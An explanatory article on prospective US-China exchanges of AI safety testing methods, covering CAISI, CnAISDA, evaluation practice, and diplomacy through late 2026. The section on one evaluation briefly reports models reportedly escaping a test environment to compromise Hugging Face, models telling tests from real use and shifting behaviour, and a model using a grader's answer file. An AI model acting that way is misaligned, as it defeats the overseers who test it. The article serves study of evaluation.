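# Technical exchanges between US and Chinese AI safety evaluation bodies

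## What is a technical exchange on AI evaluation?

A technical exchange on AI evaluation is an arrangement in which two organisations that test advanced AI models share what they know about testing. Between the United States and China, the likely participants are the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the US Commerce Department, and the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of Chinese institutions that presents itself abroad as China's AI safety institute. Exchanges could range from two officials comparing definitions to Chinese engineers testing an unreleased American model.

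Technical exchanges on AI evaluation are on the official agenda, but no public report up to early December 2026 describes one taking place. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that in September Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (super intelligence is the Trump administration's name for AI), which was to meet by November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to swap best practices for testing models before release. The leaders met in Shenzhen nine days later. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent afterwards described an understanding about military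 decisions, but the article does not mention testing.

### One evaluation, step by step

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The same model can draft letters and write software, and its developer cannot list in advance everything people will do with it, so developers and governments test it. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards work. The evaluations that matter most between the United States and China concern mass harm, such as help with weapons, major cyberattacks or loss of human control.

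Practice hacking exercises make a good example, because they are harmless and because real evaluators use them. Security students know them as "capture the flag". A teacher builds a small computer system with a deliberate flaw and hides a line of text, the flag, inside it. A student who exploits the flaw can read the text and hands it in as proof. Suppose an evaluator has forty such exercises and a new model to try them on. (The figures in this example are invented.)

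The evaluator starts from a harm, such as someone using the model to break into a hospital's network. The choice of exercises depends on who the attacker is. Easy exercises are informative if the worry is a teenager, who cannot solve them alone. For a foreign intelligence service, only the hardest exercises are informative, because the service's own staff can already solve the rest.

The tasks in an evaluation never match the real harm exactly. Each exercise contains a planted flaw, while a real network may have no flaw in that spot and may have defenders who notice an intruder. The exercises also have to run on a sealed network. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* mentions reports that OpenAI models escaped their testing environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The evaluator also has to keep the exercises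 private. If the solutions are on the web, the model may have trained on them, and a high score then reflects memory rather than skill. For this reason, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) programme described in the PYMNTS article tests models on questions they have not met before.

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability in a test, and it can change the result more than anything else the evaluator does. A model asked for each flag once, in a plain chat window, might find five of the forty. With a command line, tools for reading program code, somewhere to keep notes and many attempts, the same model might find twenty-four. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy on elicitation. The developer tests at the highest system settings, with the best supporting software available and a version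 of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, to approximate what a determined attacker could extract. Even so, it treats any single result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because elicitation techniques keep improving. A low score can therefore come from a weak model or from poor elicitation, and an outsider who sees only the score cannot tell which.

Honest evaluators can report different scores for the same model on the same exercise, even though each attempt either produces the flag or does not. Suppose the model solves an exercise on 10% of its attempts. An evaluator who uses the average success rate reports 10%. An evaluator who gives the model ten attempts and needs only one to succeed will count the exercise as solved about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Which number is better depends on the harm being assessed. The 65% is more relevant, for example, if an attacker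 can try repeatedly without being noticed.

The choice of exercises also introduces chance. A model that solves 24 of 40 exercises scores 60%, but if those 40 are a sample of all the exercises the evaluator might have written, a simple calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 45% to 75%. Two models whose scores differ by ten points on this test might be equally good. A NIST report on the problem, AI 800-3, replaces the plain average with statistical models that also estimate each question's difficulty. NIST researchers tried this on 22 frontier AI models and three popular benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) and found that it measured the uncertainty more efficiently.

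A threshold is the test result or capability level at which a developer or government requires extra precautions. For the forty exercises, it could be "solves five of the ten hardest". It is much better to set the threshold before anyone sees the results, because a developer with a finished model and a launch date has an incentive to raise it. The United States now has a real threshold. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an executive order of June 2026 has national-security agencies and CAISI use a classified benchmark of cyber ability to determine which systems count as a "covered frontier model". The benchmark is classified because a public one could reveal something about American cyber operations.

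The developer of the hacking-capable model then has to decide what to do. It could release the model anyway, delay it, restrict it to vetted security firms, or add safeguards and test again. The June order asks developers of covered models to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access before release. The people who run the test usually don't make the release decision, and CAISI has no power over it.

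### Capability, behaviour and safeguards

The test so far measures capability, meaning what the model can do when the evaluator helps it as much as possible. The same forty exercises can also test behaviour if the evaluator reads the record of the model's actions. The evaluator checks whether the model stayed on the machines it had permission to attack, and whether it exploited the planted flaw or found the answer file that the grader had carelessly left on the disk. A model can get a perfect capability score and still do badly on behaviour. However, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release for a scientific assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warns that some models can distinguish a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. Good conduct in the exercises is then weak evidence of good conduct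 outside them.

A safeguard test checks whether the version of a model that customers will get refuses harmful requests. An evaluator might pose as a user who wants help breaking into a network and see whether the model complies. Red-teaming is an adversarial form of this test in which skilled people try to make the model misbehave, for example by disguising the request or splitting it into innocent-looking pieces.

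People often confuse capability and safeguard results, and the two can look contradictory. A model that finds twenty-four flags with its refusals removed may find none with them in place, and both results are correct. If a red team gets past the refusals in an afternoon, the relevant number is twenty-four again. The safeguard result matters even less for an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, because a user can retrain the refusals away. The developer's policy quoted above therefore suggests training the model further as part of the test if the weights will be public.

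### Forms an exchange can take

Two testing bodies could do any of the following, listed from least to most intrusive.

1. Shared vocabulary. Both sides agree on what "elicitation" or "threshold" means and on which tests count as which. This sounds trivial, but Asia Society's analysts warn that if one government takes AI safety to mean mainly cyber defence while the other emphasises access to systems for evaluation, they will talk past each other. Friendly governments are not far ahead. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* concedes that consistent practices are "only beginning to emerge". Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from that country's AI safety institute, covers automated tests but excludes red-teaming, the design of new evaluations and the interpretation of results. It also leaves the special difficulties of testing AI agents,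 which is what the hacking exercises do, to other guides.
2. Briefings on method. Each side explains how it tests: how many attempts it allows, how it reports uncertainty, how it keeps questions out of training data. No model changes hands. Bessent's remark about best practices fits this form most naturally.
3. Parallel tests on a public model. The two bodies separately run the same agreed test on the same model and compare results. An open-weight model suits this best, since both can work from identical copies and neither needs the other's permission. Two American competitors came close to a more direct version. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #82*, report that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in the year to stress-test each other's public models. Nearly, and those two companies answer to the same government.
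4. Joint tests. The two bodies plan and run one test together. The American and British AI safety institutes did this with OpenAI's o1 model in 2024, an example that Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, use to show what collaboration looks like. The partners may need privileged access to each other's testing systems as well as to the model, and a hostile partner could tamper with both.
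5. Staff visits. Evaluators from one country spend days or weeks in the other's offices. Visitors learn things that nobody would put in a briefing, such as which tools the hosts rely on and which of their colleagues are any good.
6. Access to unreleased models. One side lets the other test a model before the public has it. Chinese researchers have argued that a meaningful safety assessment requires access to the system under test. In Washington, the Asia Society's analysts note, people can easily read that argument as pressure for sensitive American technology.

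Bucknall and colleagues distinguish coordination, where parties pursue a common goal independently and in parallel, from collaboration, where they pursue it jointly. On the list above, coordination ends with parallel tests and collaboration begins with joint tests. Problems seem likely to start with joint tests, because until then each body works in its own building on its own computers and can stop at any time without having given anyone else access.

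The order ranks how much access each side gives, which can differ from how much useful information it reveals. A half-hour briefing on a very effective elicitation technique could be more useful to the other side than a week's visit to an office that writes definitions. A briefing is therefore a mild step only if someone has thought about what it will reveal.

### Why rivals might want one, and why others object

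The basic argument for an exchange is that a dangerous model from either country can harm both. A criminal in a third country can download an open-weight Chinese model, or pay for an American one, and attack hospitals in Shanghai and Chicago, so each government has a stake in how well the other tests its models. Some former American officials also value safety talks for the insight they give Washington into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities, according to Chow (2026) in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*.

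The argument against these exchanges is that knowing how to test a model partly means knowing how to make it more capable. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a language model to "think step by step", which raised its performance on many tasks. Evaluators found the instruction useful for drawing out a model's full ability, and some developers have since built it into their products. An evaluator who shares such a technique has helped the other side build a better model. Sharing test tasks carries a similar risk. A safety tester can use forty graded hacking exercises to judge when a model's ability is a concern, but a team that wants a better hacking model can use them to check whether this week's version improved on last week's. The insight that Chow's former officials hope to gain is also available to Beijing on the same terms.

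The risk of helping an adversary depends on what the test measures. A method for checking whether a model invents citations reveals very little of use, while a method for measuring its skill at breaking into power stations could reveal a good deal, including what the testers know about power stations. Bucknall and colleagues consider evaluation a harder area for rivals to cooperate on than shared protocols or ways of verifying claims about AI systems, but they do not advise against it.

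## Who tests frontier models in the United States and in China?

The main American tester is CAISI, a small office inside NIST, and leading developers give it access to their models voluntarily. China has no direct equivalent. Several member institutions of CnAISDA test models, but CnAISDA itself does not. In both countries, most of the people who can decide what happens to a dangerous model work outside these testing organizations.

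### CAISI's job, staff and money

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and made it part of NIST, the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. The institute nearly didn't survive the change of president. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) recounts that Trump rescinded Biden's AI order within hours of taking office and that the institute's founding director resigned soon afterwards. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation but kept many of its core functions.

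NIST says CAISI leads evaluations of "U.S. and adversary systems" and works with developers who want to test their models for national-security capabilities. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI have agreed to let it evaluate advanced models, according to Asia Society's analysts. Congress has not written any of these duties into law, and a company that stopped cooperating would not break any rule.

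CAISI has about $15 million to spend in 2026, of which $10 million is its regular annual appropriation. The Associated Press counts only the appropriation in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Transformer, a publication about AI policy, gives the higher figure in *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* because it adds half of a $10 million loan that CAISI is spending over two years. The loan comes from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading agencies' technology. It is probably the $10 million that the Fund awarded to the AI Safety Institute in 2024, which MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported at the time. When the loan runs out, CAISI's budget will fall back to $10 million a year unless Congress raises the appropriation.

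The comparisons with Britain fit this reading. The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of the British institute's, while Transformer puts British funding at almost six times CAISI's. Both ratios imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million. The British institute's staff is more than three times as large, which suggests that CAISI employs dozens of people, rather than hundreds, to check systems that cost billions of dollars to train.

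Transformer reports a widespread view that CAISI has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on making models behave as intended. CAISI's results are harder to judge. OpenAI's published documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have found less, or it may have reported its findings privately to the government.

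CAISI may get more money, but not much soon. In late June, a House committee took up the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would authorise up to $20 million for CAISI and write its current role into law. A separate draft bill would authorise $100 million, but Transformer considered it very unlikely to pass in this Congress.

### CAISI in 2026

CAISI lost two directors in 2026. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Asia Society's analysts attribute his removal to his time at Anthropic, which had been in a dispute with the Department of War. His successor, Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. In November CAISI still had no permanent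 director.

CAISI's public work stopped over the same months. In May, an announcement about testing with Microsoft, Google and xAI disappeared from the Commerce Department's website. White House officials had ordered its removal, according to a Wall Street Journal report republished in the Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The Journal also reported that in June, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while they implemented a new executive order. CAISI continued testing models for the government.

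The halt has lasted longer than its stated reason would suggest, since the 60 days the order gave agencies to build their new testing process ended on 1 August. Congress began asking about the missing reports that month, and in November the Associated Press reported that CAISI was still not publishing. Some officials who spoke to the Journal saw a struggle over territory from the start. They thought Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over evaluation, and that the order told a new group to do work CAISI was already doing.

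In October the White House reportedly went further, with a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Reuters relayed this from The Information, which cited a White House official and did not name the three. In November the Associated Press described a more modest change, citing two former officials who said CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It is unclear whether anyone has moved.

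Critics quoted by the Associated Press worry that the White House could alter or mute findings that the technology industry dislikes. Others think being closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and money. The move could help an exchange with China, because testers who work near the president can find out quickly what they may share. It could also hinder one, because their Chinese counterparts would have more reason to read any American result as a political statement.

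CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), probably because of a September order requiring federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* describes the order.

Even after this year, CAISI could contribute a good deal to an exchange. Its staff have published on how to measure AI systems, and they belong to an international network of testing bodies that has listed its key practices and open questions, as NIST reports. CAISI has some experience of exchange with a friendly government through its agreement with the British institute to share research and model testing. It also knows how government testers can work alongside private developers. But its work on "adversary systems" makes an exchange with China awkward, because Chinese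 officials would be comparing methods with the office that evaluates Chinese models for the US government. Asia Society's analysts think CAISI's assessments of Chinese models, which have sometimes become politicised, make it a difficult formal counterpart.

### The June order and the classified tests

Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency in charge of developing the classified cyber benchmark. The director of the NSA, which handles both intelligence and cyber defense, decides which models count as covered.

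The order never mentions CAISI. The agencies must consult the Commerce Secretary, through the director of NIST, when they design the process. For the designation, the NSA director consults various White House and security officials, but the order lists no one from Commerce. Asia Society's analysts nevertheless describe the benchmarking as a joint effort of the security agencies and CAISI, and CNA reports that CAISI has a role in the administration's testing framework. CAISI may therefore have a larger role in practice than the order gives it.

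A developer that joins the voluntary scheme can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, the government gets a window of up to 30 days before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The public release may come later still. An unsigned draft had set the window at 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. The signed order also states that this part does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

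The order covers only cyber abilities, but classified testing for nuclear risk began earlier. Since April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, has worked with the national laboratories to test, in a Top Secret environment, whether Anthropic's models could contribute to nuclear or radiological proliferation. Asia Society's analysts knew of no other part of the US government that had made classified evaluation of frontier models an ongoing practice.

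To judge whether a model's answer about weapon design is useful or nonsense, a tester has to know how nuclear weapons work. NNSA's staff do, and hardly anyone outside a weapons programme does. Because the tests depend on that knowledge, they are very hard to share with a foreign government. NNSA and Anthropic have also built programs called classifiers that flag dangerous nuclear conversations, and they are sharing the method with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. If NNSA ever brought something to an exchange with China, this method would be an easier choice than the tests because private companies already have it.

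### How CnAISDA came about

CnAISDA grew out of several years of work by a small group of well-connected Chinese scientists and policy experts. They include Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award (computing's highest prize), and Xue Lan, an adviser to China's cabinet. The American and British institutes served as a model. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, several Chinese speakers welcomed the idea of a Chinese AI safety institute. A month later, the Communist Party's leadership adopted the goal of creating a system to supervise and regulate AI safety.

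Several groups then competed to become the national institute. Singer and colleagues describe new bodies opening in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites that claimed to represent a Chinese institute. CnAISDA ended the competition by including many of these groups, which gave the government a body to represent China abroad without having to choose among them.

February 2025 is the better founding date for CnAISDA, because the network made its public debut then, at a side event of the Paris AI Action Summit. Asia Society's analysts also use that date. In September 2024, Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had shown a slide naming a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network" during a speech at the United Nations. That is very close to CnAISDA's Chinese name, but no official announcement followed for months.

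The body's Chinese name still includes the word "network" and puts development before safety. The English name uses "association" instead and puts safety first. Singer and colleagues suggest that the founders wanted to stress safety to foreigners and development at home.

CnAISDA's members are Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory, and two research bodies linked to the industry ministry: the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID). Tsinghua is the central member, and CnAISDA's listed address and telephone number are both there. CCID is a surprising member, since it mostly does research for the industry ministry and supports trade associations. Singer and colleagues guess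 that it either handles coordination or speaks for industrial development among the safety experts.

In mid-2025, Singer and colleagues found that CnAISDA appeared to have no dedicated staff, research teams or budget, and that its website seemed to exist only in English. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who announced the launch, wrote that it had government support, but the researchers could not establish which ministry had given it. CnAISDA advises the government and represents China in discussions abroad. It has no regulatory power over Chinese developers, and Asia Society's more recent analysis confirms that it does not test models. If CAISI agreed to exchange methods with CnAISDA, CnAISDA's members would have to supply the Chinese ones.

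### Who regulates and who tests in China

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has the most direct power over AI products. Generative AI services must go through its filing and registration system, and developers of large language models must complete security assessments. China therefore requires testing, while the United States does not. But under China's 2023 rules on generative AI, these assessments focus mainly on politically sensitive content. The CAC's head, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department.

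Other ministries have related roles, but none specialises in judging the risks of frontier models. The industry ministry handles technical standards, the public security ministry enforces cybersecurity rules, and the state planning commission has influence through investment and infrastructure.

TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, has written the closest thing the country has to an official list of frontier risks. It issued the *AI Safety Governance Framework* in September 2024 and a second version a year later, together with China's computer emergency response centre and under the CAC's guidance. Version 2.0 covers loss of control and the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and it introduces a system for grading risks. Asia Society's analysts see it as a natural reference document for talks with the United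 States. TC260 could contribute its definitions and grading system to an exchange about vocabulary.

In China, the testing experience is in the research institutes. Singer and colleagues name CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence as members of CnAISDA that have done substantial work on safety evaluation. Some of their tests check for content the government dislikes. Others resemble Western tests for catastrophic risk, such as testing whether a model could advise someone on making dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues add that the quality and nature of these evaluations are sometimes unclear, so CAISI might first want to learn how the Chinese institutes test.

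Each institute would bring something different:

- Shanghai AI Laboratory published a *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* in July 2025 with Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that connects Chinese and foreign safety researchers. It is probably the closest match to CAISI's interests.
- CAICT has links to industry. An alliance of AI companies that works under the industry ministry's guidance has published safety commitments signed by seventeen Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, and Singer and colleagues see CAICT and the alliance as possible channels for aligning them with international standards.
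- The Beijing Academy has already worked with Singapore on red-teaming, so it has done joint work across borders. But the US government has put it on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, which would make its participation awkward.
- The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which Zeng Yi directs, is a city-level counterpart to the national institutes and also appears to test Chinese models.

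Chinese testers seem to have less access to unreleased models than CAISI does. Asia Society's analysts report that CnAISDA has good relations with the leading Chinese developers, but they have not seen evaluators integrated into those companies as CAISI's are in American ones, or arrangements for testing under classified conditions with the security services. This gap may matter less than it would in the United States, because many leading Chinese models are open-weight and anyone can test them after release. But a Chinese institute will often learn what a model can do at the same time as everyone else.

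### The gap between expertise and authority

Asia Society's analysts argue that the US and Chinese systems share a weakness, which they call the expertise-authority gap. The people who know most about testing frontier models lack the power to act on the results. That power belongs to people without the specialised skill to evaluate the models. The analysts think this could stall a dialogue even when both presidents want one, because no participant could both understand a technical proposal and commit a government to it.

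The best American evidence on how much testing influences government decisions comes from 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model involved days before it went offline, and that Fall was briefed on its technical capabilities. Neither appears to have had much influence on the decision, which came out of a contest among people with influence over the president, including Bessent, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, the investor David Sacks and several business leaders.

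Authority has since moved further from the testers. In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, and none of its leaders comes from the Commerce Department. According to the Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, they are the Director of National Intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office.

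The analysts' own account shows that the gap exists but is narrower than the phrase suggests. The NSA has considerable AI expertise, and since June its director has decided which models count as covered. NNSA can test models for nuclear risks in ways few others could. In China, the CAC can require assessments and has technical bodies to help with them. Each of these arrangements combines expertise with authority, but covers only one kind of risk. Neither country has an institution that can judge a frontier model across cyber, biological and control risks and then act on the results.

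CAISI and CnAISDA could not deliver an agreement to delay dangerous models, because that would need officials with power over releases. To discuss how many attempts to give a model in a test, the testers would need only permission to talk and someone above them who understood what they were revealing.

That permission would have to come through officials who do not test models themselves. Bessent leads the American side of the trade negotiations that produced the AI dialogue. His department, the Treasury, also has a leading role in the June order, but it has few staff for this work and little experience with AI. China's foreign ministry can represent the country in talks but cannot direct the CAC, the industry ministry or the security services, and it relies on outside experts, many of them at Tsinghua.

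Asia Society's analysts hope that a dialogue will push China to concentrate testing in a few CnAISDA members with real powers. Until then, American testers who want to compare methods would learn more from Shanghai AI Laboratory or CAICT than from CnAISDA itself. Chinese testers would have to work out whether CAISI, the NSA or the White House now speaks for the United States on testing.

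## What have the two governments agreed to exchange, and what do analysts propose?

Neither government has published a commitment to share methods for testing AI models. The closest is a sentence in Bessent's speech of 10 November 2026, in which he said only what he expected to happen. The other official texts since 2024 are vaguer. Analysts have been much more specific, but they disagree about who should take part and whether to start with hacking or weapons of mass destruction.

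### Geneva, 2024

The two governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Six months earlier, at a summit in Woodside, California, Biden and Xi had agreed that government experts should discuss the risks of advanced AI. The White House National Security Council's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson* (2024) reports that the two sides "exchanged perspectives on their respective approaches to AI safety and risk management", but does not mention testing.

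The Americans raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese objected to American restrictions on China's AI sector, including controls on chip exports, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The delegations produced no joint statement or project. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the outcomes "modest".

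In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but this involved no exchange of methods. The channel then lapsed. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) reports that the planned second round never reached the agenda after Trump returned to office.

American accounts tend to attribute the failure to who attended the talks. Singer writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) that the United States brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China brought foreign-policy experts who wanted Washington to lift export controls. MacCarthy and Schonander describe the same mismatch in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) and think it explains why the talks turned to politics and trade.

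The White House listed China's science ministry, its industry ministry, the state planning commission and the Cyberspace Administration of China among the delegation, so several agencies that regulate AI or set its technical standards took part. A National Security Council (NSC) official and a State Department envoy led the American side. The Commerce Department also attended, but the White House statement does not mention its AI Safety Institute. Asia Society's analysts argue that the channel did not survive the change of president because it relied on generalist diplomats and NSC staff, with no technically capable institution behind it on either side.

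The two governments also wanted different things from the meeting. China's foreign ministry ran its side through its North America department. Geopolitechs takes this as a sign that Beijing saw the talks largely as a way to steady the wider relationship, much as it had used climate talks. Washington wanted a specialised channel on AI risk. Sending more Chinese engineers would not have settled that difference, which the two governments needed to resolve before the Geneva meeting.

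### Beijing, May 2026

AI returned to the agenda when Trump visited Beijing on 13–15 May 2026. Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices for AI "to make sure non-state actors don't get ahold of these models". Trump told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails but found them hard to propose "when we are competing with each other".

*President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), the White House's official summary of the visit, covers rare earths, Boeing aircraft and beef but does not mention AI. *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, formally announced on 19 May that the two leaders had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. He gave no agenda. An American official had already named a subject for the dialogue, but the US government had not yet announced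 the dialogue itself.

When Bessent spoke of "best practices" in May, he was talking about keeping powerful models away from criminals and terrorists, and he did not obviously mean testing. The Fudan researchers also quote him as telling Reuters that the United States would put "U.S. best practices and U.S. values" into AI models and then "roll those out to the world". That describes one country spreading its own methods, and the researchers read it as an attempt to set global norms.

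### Washington, September 2026

Bessent had expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they took about eighteen. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* relayed a Reuters report that Bessent would lead the American side. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology policy, told Reuters that the two sides would probably try to agree on basic terms at the first meeting, such as what counts as a frontier model.

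The two sides held the session during their eighth round of trade talks, just before Xi's state visit to Washington. China's commerce ministry called it the first AI dialogue under the "economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). By the Chinese account, then, the 2026 dialogue was part of the trade negotiations. The Geneva meeting was separate and took place under the foreign ministry and the NSC.

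*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) prints the summit's two official texts. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", in which the two sides would "exchange views" on the technology's risks and benefits. China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" with the same purpose. The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology SI, Berkowitz reports, but the Chinese text calls it AI throughout. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and the State Council "in November 2026". Both also announced a channel for reporting AI incidents, which is separate from testing.

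These differences are small. Neither passage mentions testing or evaluation, or names an institution that would conduct the talks. Officials could "exchange views on risks" without sharing details of their testing methods, such as how many attempts a model gets at a test.

### Bessent's sentence and the Shenzhen summit

The only official wording that clearly covers testing comes from Bessent's prepared remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November. According to The Straits Times, he said he expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". The phrase was probably deliberate, since the remarks were prepared, and "exchange" is a more reciprocal word than "roll out".

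Still, this was one official's expectation, announced to an American audience, and he did not say who would take part in the exchanges. Three days later VOA, the American broadcaster, described the plans as a practical test for the relationship and noted that Bessent had not said whether even the incident channel agreed in September was working.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that, in China's account, they agreed to draw up an action plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". The White House had not released its own account when CNA published its analysis. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese news agency Xinhua, which reported Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. Bessent spoke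 afterwards about human control of military decisions, which is a different subject, and no written statement included even that understanding.

On 20 November Trump went further than anyone had before, telling reporters, "So, President Xi and I agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails," according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). In September he had been reluctant to add any. He did not say what the guardrails would be, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply. They could be shared tests, a ban on certain uses, or just a restatement of the military understanding.

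By early December neither government had announced a testing exchange, named anyone who would take part in one, or published a record of a November session of the dialogue. The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami in December, which Xi plans to attend and where he would meet Trump for the fourth time this year. The American officials involved may change before then. In November Trump replaced the national cyber director, whose office had been trying to gain more control over AI testing.

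### What the analysts propose

The most useful proposals come from four American institutions and three Chinese scholars. *A Blueprint for a Functional China-US Working Group on AI* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, appeared two and a half weeks before the Geneva talks. Singer wrote for the Carnegie Endowment on the eve of the Beijing summit. MacCarthy and Schonander wrote for the Brookings Institution in July, the same month as Asia Society's analysis. The Chinese scholars, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University and Sun Chenghao and Xiao Qian of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, published their views around the time of the Beijing summit. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarises those views in English.

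| Proposal | Who takes part | Topics | Order | Off the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | A regular government working group | Testing standards and procedures, human control of nuclear weapons | Grievances briefly, then shared interests | Nothing entirely, but little time for export controls or human rights |
| Singer | Governments, with American developers advising Washington | How to test for extreme risks | Testing first, global measures later | Chips in return for safety promises, sensitive prompts, dual-use biology |
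| MacCarthy and Schonander | Agency experts and senior officials | Cyber, weapons, reliability; how to test for them and reduce them | Information first, red lines only after trust grows | Export controls, limits on open models, Chinese access to US models |
| Asia Society | Expert bodies and developers, under political oversight | Cyber and biosecurity misuse, perhaps loss of control | Possibly chemical, biological and nuclear risks first | No explicit list |
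| Cai | The two countries as equals, within governance open to the Global South | Evaluation methods, red-teaming, incident reports, deepfake detection | High-risk issues only | Frameworks that Washington defines alone |
| Sun | The two countries, then other nuclear powers | Nuclear command, loss of control, terrorist misuse | Build on the 2024 nuclear understanding | A total ban on AI in nuclear command |

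Among the Chinese authors, Xiao makes the proposals closest to Bessent's statement. She calls a sweeping framework for cooperation unrealistic and suggests narrow projects, including technical exchanges on safety evaluation and talks about terminology. She also suggests joint or parallel exercises simulating an AI emergency.

CNAS made the earliest case for testing as a topic for exchange. It argued in 2024 that testing standards were mostly a civilian matter, and that two rivals could talk more candidly if they left security out. This was reasonable at the time, but part of the argument is now out of date. Since June 2026, the US government's main test of frontier models has been the classified cyber benchmark. The two governments could still discuss civilian testing, but that would leave out the tests Washington cares about most.

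Singer's argument for starting with testing is stronger. He points out that AI tests in both countries are young, complicated and mostly unstandardised, so each side has something to learn. He also thinks China takes extreme risks more seriously than it did at the time of Geneva. He notes that Shanghai AI Laboratory built its own evaluations for such risks, and that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the laboratory's results resembled his company's. That is encouraging, but one executive's comparison of results does not show that the two organisations test in the same way.

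### An exchange or a negotiation?

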